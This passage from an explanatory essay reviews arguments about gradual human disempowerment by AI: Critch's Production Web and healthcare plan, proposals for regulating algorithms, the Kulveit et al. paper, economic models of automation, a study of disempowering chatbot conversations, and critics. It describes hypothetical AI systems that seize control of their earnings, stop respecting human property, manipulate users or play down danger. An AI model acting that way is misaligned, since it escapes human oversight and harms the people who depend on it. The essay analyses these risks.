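He also supports social movements that celebrate humanity and laws that require human involvement in industry, partly so that somebody is accountable. He concentrates on business because he thinks effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, has neglected it in favor of government policy and technical research. His main example is GPT-4. He thinks releasing it as a product anyone could try did far more to make people aware of AGI than all the earlier policy reports.

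Critch prefers healthcare to the other human industries partly for geopolitical reasons. He doesn't expect the United States to be very alarmed if China's hospitals become much better than America's, whereas big advances in AI for education or entertainment would look more like propaganda. Developers working on healthcare also have to work out what it means for AI to take care of someone while respecting their autonomy and informed consent. And their work would help people now, so it would be worth doing even if humanity died out later.

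Critch chose a problem that he expected to become obvious only in five or ten years, because he thought loss of control was already getting more attention. He still spent 1 to 1.5 days a week on loss of control.

Critch previously ran his company, Encultured AI, as a small video game business and tried to study caretaking relationships inside games. By 2024, patients could hire the company to collect their medical records, research a health question and help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. Encultured's *Client waitlist form for patients & clinicians interested in AI-assisted healthcare* also offers support for clinicians. It lists several brand names the company is trying out, including HealthcareAgents and BayesMed. According to the form, most clients are in the United States. Critch also hoped to begin research on extending human life between 2027 and 2030.

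Services like these could help patients a great deal without affecting the chance of extinction. The larger plan would work only if healthcare companies became rich and powerful enough to shape economic policy, and then used that power to protect people in general. They might use it to lobby for higher prices instead.

The commenter who asked about faster routes to extinction also asked how humans could hold on to favorable rules without any economic, political or military power to enforce them. Critch said he had no model for that. He wrote that, almost by definition, people must keep some power over machines to avoid extinction, and that they still have some in healthcare because they are its end consumers. His plan is therefore to keep people from losing their power, and it offers little help if they have already lost it.

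Consumers only have power if they can pay. In a fully automated economy most people would have no wages, so they would buy healthcare with savings, investment income or government money. A healthcare company would have a strong interest in keeping those payments coming, which is useful, but it couldn't create the money itself. The plan needs some way for people to keep an income after they stop working.

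Another commenter argued that machines can scale up so easily that anything specific to humans will soon be tiny by comparison and easy to ignore. In this view, people would survive only if some powerful machines chose to share the benefits of their scale. The commenter added that if people could upload their minds to computers, medicine for human bodies would be mostly unnecessary.

Critch's plan could work even if human industries are small, as long as humans still control the government. Farming is a small part of most rich economies, but farmers still win subsidies from human politicians who need votes. Human industries could lose that kind of influence in Critch and Tsimerman's story, where humans end up as a minority of the voters.

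### Regulating the automated economy

In 2023, Critch and Russell proposed more direct controls, with governments regulating algorithms as strictly as food and drugs. Lead in food can slowly damage people's mental health in amounts too small to notice in a single meal, so the authorities test food instead of waiting for complaints. An algorithm might also do harm too gradually for any one user to detect.

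Regulators would first need a way to classify algorithms. Critch and Russell suggest starting from something like the Unified Modeling Language, which engineers use to diagram computer systems and how people interact with them. Regulators could also require companies to report their use of computing power, as they already do with money and controlled substances. Critch and Russell cite a 2023 proposal by Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, that US companies report large clusters of AI chips, training runs and models. His example thresholds were 1,000 chips, 10²⁷ bit operations and 100 billion parameters.

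Critch and Russell imagine a company whose automated testing system learns to win users by making them cause problems for one another. An employee arranges an outside audit, but the system is too opaque for the auditors to prove anything, and the company carries on. Critch and Russell therefore want AI whose decisions humans can interpret, which would also make it harder for indifferent owners to ignore such problems.

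Testing products and auditing companies one at a time could miss the Production Web, because the danger comes from how the companies interact. Critch and Russell want one or more institutions to watch the "algorithmic economy" as a whole and assess whether humanity can still shut it down or redirect it. They think this will require a new discipline that combines control theory, operations research, economics, law and political theory.

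This is their most relevant proposal, since it addresses the failure to agree on when to stop. Matheny's thresholds would reveal a big training run, but not a slow increase in trade between automated firms. To detect a closed loop, an institution would need to know how much of their output these firms sell to one another, and which essential supplies and repairs still depend on people.

It would also need authority in many countries. Critch and Russell warn that unless rules like Europe's data protection law spread widely, they may only determine *where* harmful algorithms operate. Successionists would have good reason to move their companies to the most permissive country, and its government might welcome the money.

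## What has work on gradual disempowerment added, and how well does the argument hold?

*Gradual disempowerment* is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation in them. One worry is that a government that welcomes money from automated companies may come to need those companies more than its own people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out the theory in *Position*, which first appeared in January 2025, three months after Critch named industrial dehumanization. David Krueger, one of the paper's six authors, also wrote *ARCHES* with Critch.

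The gradual disempowerment argument starts with two reasons societies serve people. People deliberately steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and institutions need people in order to run. An employer needs workers who are well enough to work, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers. Nobody has to vote for the protection that comes from being needed, so people may not notice when it goes. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, institutions no longer need people. Deliberate control then weakens too, because people have less money to spend and can no longer threaten to strike.

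For the United States, Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at nearly 70% of GDP and labor's share of income at about 60%. If wages collapse, most households will need another source of money to keep influencing what the economy makes. But consumer spending could stay at 70% of GDP while a few rich owners did nearly all of it. GDP also leaves out most of what companies sell to one another, so a machine economy that supplied only itself would show up mostly as investment in new factories and equipment. A long shift from consumption to investment might be a warning sign, but a weak one, because China has invested around 40% of its GDP for years without having such a machine economy.

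Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of lost economic power. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today, but their share of wealth and decisions keeps shrinking. In *absolute* disempowerment, the only one of the two that kills people, they can no longer get what they need because AI-run businesses outbid them for things like land and energy.

### Culture and the state

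Culture, like the economy, has depended on people. An ideology that stopped its followers from working or raising children usually died out with them. Once AI systems make most of the news, songs and conversation, harmful ideas could spread without that check. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a long and skeptical reply to the paper, praises this point but finds it incomplete. It argues that people with money would still decide what to watch and read, and that others would copy those who were visibly doing well.

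The section on states compares a government funded by AI to one funded by oil. *Position* (2026), a different paper with the same short title, uses this comparison to argue for a "token tax" on the output of AI models. It urges governments to pass one soon, before they lose the incentive to look after citizens whose work no longer pays for the state. It gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples of what happens otherwise, claiming that most citizens there live in abject poverty.

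That claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens while giving them little say. They are better examples of relative disempowerment than of absolute disempowerment. Norway suggests that a state can live partly on resource income and still answer to voters. It was already a democracy when it found oil, which also supports the case for acting early.

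Oil states still need human security forces, however. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who fears this has to keep at least some of the population content. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated security forces to remove that limit, a change with no close precedent in the history of oil states.

People who lose influence in one of these systems would normally use another to regain it. Voters can tax a company, and campaigners can shame an official. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this fails when AI weakens human influence in every system at once. Businesses that depend little on human workers can pay for lobbying and media, the media can make further automation seem natural, and governments can then change the law to suit it. All of these things already happen, but the paper doesn't estimate how strong their combined effect would be or compare it with the forces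 opposing it.

### What the paper would do about it

Kulveit and colleagues want better measurements, such as AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labor and ordinary capital. They would also limit AI's influence, for example by requiring human oversight of important decisions and taxing AI revenue more heavily as it grows. To strengthen people's influence, they suggest giving citizens AI delegates that argue for their interests. They also call for research on how to keep a whole civilization aligned with human interests, which they don't think anyone knows how to do.

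Most of these remedies depend on public institutions, whereas Critch's plan relies on businesses whose customers may no longer earn wages. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) propose "universal basic capital", which could keep those customers paying by giving everyone an unsellable share of the income from capital.

They doubt that a token tax would work for long. In their model, AI software eventually becomes so plentiful that its share of income falls toward zero, and nearly all income goes to the chips and robots it runs on. A tax on software would then raise very little, so they would tax the hardware or spread its ownership. They assume that no AI takeover has happened and that governments still want to redistribute. Kulveit and colleagues worry about the second assumption.

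### How the argument differs from Critch's

Critch's 2021 story is mainly about companies, with banks and regulators failing to keep up. Gradual disempowerment gives culture and the state equal weight, which helps explain why those regulators would fail. The difference narrowed in July 2025, when Critch and Tsimerman added robot voters and AI politicians.

Human intent matters less in the newer theory. By 2024, Critch was relying on a minority who knowingly tolerate extinction, whereas Kulveit and colleagues assume only that people follow ordinary incentives. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on Critch's shaky estimate of how many successionists there are, but it has to explain why people who want to live would keep following those incentives.

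The predicted outcomes also differ. Kulveit and colleagues give no estimate comparable to Critch's 50% for extinction, and they count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even if everybody survives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment more strictly: people must lose meaningful influence over civilization and have no realistic way to regain it. They might still be numerous and prosperous. The second condition is very hard to check in advance, since many oppressed populations have regained influence after seeming to have no way to do so.

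Evidence that people are losing influence therefore supports only part of Critch's argument. His argument also requires that the machine economy ruin or buy up what people live on before anyone restores human control.

### Who would own the machines?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that human wages will disappear but questions whether human wealth would. It argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the machines' owners, who are human. Even if AI systems did earn wages, companies could make more systems so quickly that competition might push their pay down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax that pay at more than 50%. The piece also doubts, as Christiano does, that competition would take control away from owners.

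On this view, the likely result is a small and immensely powerful group of owners and officials. For everyone else, that could be as bad as what Kulveit and colleagues describe. But honest AI advisers could help the few at the top save themselves, much as Shulman argued. The critic guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Critch's ranking is nearly the reverse. He considers industrial dehumanization much more likely than loss of control, although his category doesn't require alignment to be solved.

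David Duvenaud, one of the six authors, answered this in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin by pointing to the English aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings kept their thrones but became figureheads. The comparison shows that owning almost everything at the start doesn't guarantee power later. But other humans built the factories, and the aristocrats who lost influence mostly stayed comfortable. Unlike the aristocrats, today's owners of AI companies also hold the new source of wealth.

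Humans could still lose ownership through legal means. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, the robots with legal rights promise their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. Only a tiny fraction of humans still matter economically, because they own robots in places that still let people own machines more intelligent than themselves. In a more ordinary case, a philanthropist could set up a foundation to advance science and put AI systems in control of it, and they would reinvest everything it earns. Even if those systems followed their instructions perfectly, no human would ever receive the income.

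### What the economic models add

Scott Alexander's old puzzle about the closed loop was who would pay for it. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, turn that into a precise question. Continued automation needs investment, investment needs savings, and some of those savings now come from workers. Automation reaches "breakaway" when

savings from capital income + savings from AI income ≥ investment needed to continue automating.

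Suppose, for illustration, that national income is 100. Workers receive 60 and save 6, while the owners of machines and AI receive 40 and save 40% of it, or 16. If further automation costs 20, the owners can't pay for it alone. Suppose automation then raises the owners' share to 60% but disrupts the economy so much that income falls to 95. The owners now receive 57 and save about 23, which is enough. Edhan and Hellman prove more generally that automation can become better able to pay for itself even while it reduces total output.

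Before breakaway, automation can also cut off its own funding. If workers lose their income before machines earn enough to replace the workers' savings, too little money is left to invest in more machines. Critch's scenario doesn't include this limit, though it may be weak in practice because rich owners already do much of the saving.

Breakaway concerns money, so it doesn't show that machines can mine, build and repair everything without people. It also doesn't mean that human income must vanish. In the model, more AI labor lowers total wages if it is a close enough substitute for human labor and raises them if it isn't. Total wages can fall even if pay in the remaining human jobs holds steady or rises, because there are fewer of those jobs.

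Whether AI can do *every* essential task matters even more in the model that Growiec and colleagues use. If some tasks still need people, those tasks become the bottleneck, and human workers keep a substantial share of income in the long run. If AI can do all of them, the human share falls toward zero. The Production Web scenario has the same weak point, because it also depends on AI being able to do every essential task.

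Growiec and colleagues also describe a "dual" economy, citing Critch and Russell. AI systems control their own earnings and accumulate capital alongside a slower human economy, while respecting human property. The human share still shrinks because the AI economy grows faster. The two sides may then fight over land, energy or minerals, and the AI systems may stop respecting human property. That is close to Critch's ending, but Growiec and colleagues assume that AI systems have already gained control of their earnings, either because their managers handed it over or because the systems seized it. They don't explain why owners would let this happen, which was the skeptical critic's question.

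*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) offers part of an explanation. In its model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially, but the cost of checking the result does not fall, because checking takes human time. As the gap widens, it becomes rational for each company to use AI systems that nobody has properly checked. Using AI to check AI creates false confidence if both have the same blind spots. In Critch's scenario, a board of directors cancels its alignment check-ins to keep up with rivals, as the model predicts. But in the model the danger depends on AI errors going unnoticed, so it also supports the view that the basic problem is misalignment.

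### Signs of disempowerment in chatbot use

Douglas and Duvenaud, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, have since helped look for a related problem in real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from about a week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions.

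Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Some users sent romantic messages exactly as Claude had written them. A few later regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

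Users rated these risky conversations higher than average. This finding is the most useful for the larger argument because it suggests that customer choice, one of people's main ways to steer the economy, may sometimes reward products that weaken their judgment. Risky conversations also became more common in user-submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the mix of people who send feedback may have changed.

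The study measures something different from what Kulveit and colleagues predict. A laid-off factory manager who understands what happened to her has lost economic power, but nothing in her chats would count as disempowering. Sharma and colleagues suggest one connection, which is still a hypothesis. People working with AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the AI replaces their values with its own without their noticing, important work could drift away from what humans want long before machines do all of it.

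### Would nothing stop it?

Both Critch and Kulveit's group assume that competition keeps pushing in the same direction and that no counterforce is strong enough to stop it. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong questioned this in a comment on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In almost every version of the Production Web, a large part of the economy quickly adopts whatever is most efficient, but real firms don't always do this. A big company can stay inefficient for a long time without failing, and customers may turn against a business that replaces its staff. The reviewer otherwise admired the post and expected that more work on the scenarios could deal with most of these factors.

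Inefficiency weakens Critch's timetable much more than his mechanism. A hospital chain or utility with loyal customers and a friendly regulator might keep its human managers for 20 years after software could replace them. That delay would make his forecast for the 2030s wrong and give people more time to act, but it wouldn't stop the process if automated rivals kept gaining market share.

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks people would resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that slows it. He says they treat people as passive, even though disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organized resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm laborers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went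 on strike partly over AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than the loom-breakers were.

He imagines politics splitting between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and a resistance movement of people who have lost work or autonomy. He also doubts that every country would automate in the same way. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, and China's government has tighter control over companies and public debate.

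Not all of Jedlička's examples support his argument. The machine-breakers lost, and he concedes that their direct effect was often short-lived. The writers were in a stronger position because the studios still needed their scripts. A strike works by withholding labor, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take that power away. They also expect whoever gains economic power to use it to influence politics and culture, so the loyalists might have more money, favorable media coverage, and eventually an automated police force. Resistance is most likely to succeed early, while companies and armies still depend on people.

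Different national policies can slow disempowerment only if cautious countries can stay cautious. In one version of the Production Web, these countries relax their rules or fall behind. But the pressure to relax them depends on how much a country loses by waiting, and a large market like the European Union can often make foreign companies follow its rules in order to sell there.

Jedlička's criticism seriously weakens the idea of a smooth slide into powerlessness. It does less to show that the outcome would be good, and he doesn't claim it would be. He expects severe social conflict, perhaps before the most advanced AI arrives, and war is one of Critch's routes to extinction.

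*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* agrees that people could respond to a slow problem as it emerges, with help from AI. But its author also tried to build the best case for the other side and found it more convincing than expected. In that scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete in several rival blocs. People who profit from slightly misaligned AI excuse it by coming to believe that the distant future doesn't matter or that machines deserve to inherit the Earth. They prefer AI that plays down the danger, and companies sell it to them. The minority who want the truth hold back from starting AI companies and lose ground. Competition produces successionism in this scenario, so Critch's argument wouldn't need many successionists at the start.

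No one has a good way to weigh these possibilities yet. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* says it is very uncertain how likely the scenarios are, partly because they are hard to separate from the risk of power-seeking AI. It still says that some people should work on the problem.

### How far automation has gone

AI is spreading through the economy, but Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) show that only a quarter of US businesses use it. A firm can count as a user without replacing any workers, so the figure is weak evidence of who makes decisions. It does suggest that competition hasn't yet forced most firms to automate, which is what the LessWrong reviewer would expect.

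Capabilities are moving faster. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3%. An agent that still fails on most projects can't run a company's whole workflow, but after a jump of this size in 13 months, it is risky to assume that agents will keep failing. The index also covers only work that a freelancer can deliver as a file, while a closed industrial loop would require physical work such as pouring concrete and replacing worn bearings.

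Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) describes a humanoid robot that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept for a narrow job in a factory that people designed, supplied and maintained. At that rate, a line handling 1,000 parts a shift would still have about 40 failures for somebody to sort out. The result makes it more plausible that machines could staff a factory, but in the Production Web they would also have to mine the metal, make the chips, keep the power on and repair one another.

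None of these figures measures how much automated companies trade with each other, or how long they could keep running if people stopped helping. Even if the share rose from a quarter of businesses to all of them, they might all still depend on human electricians.
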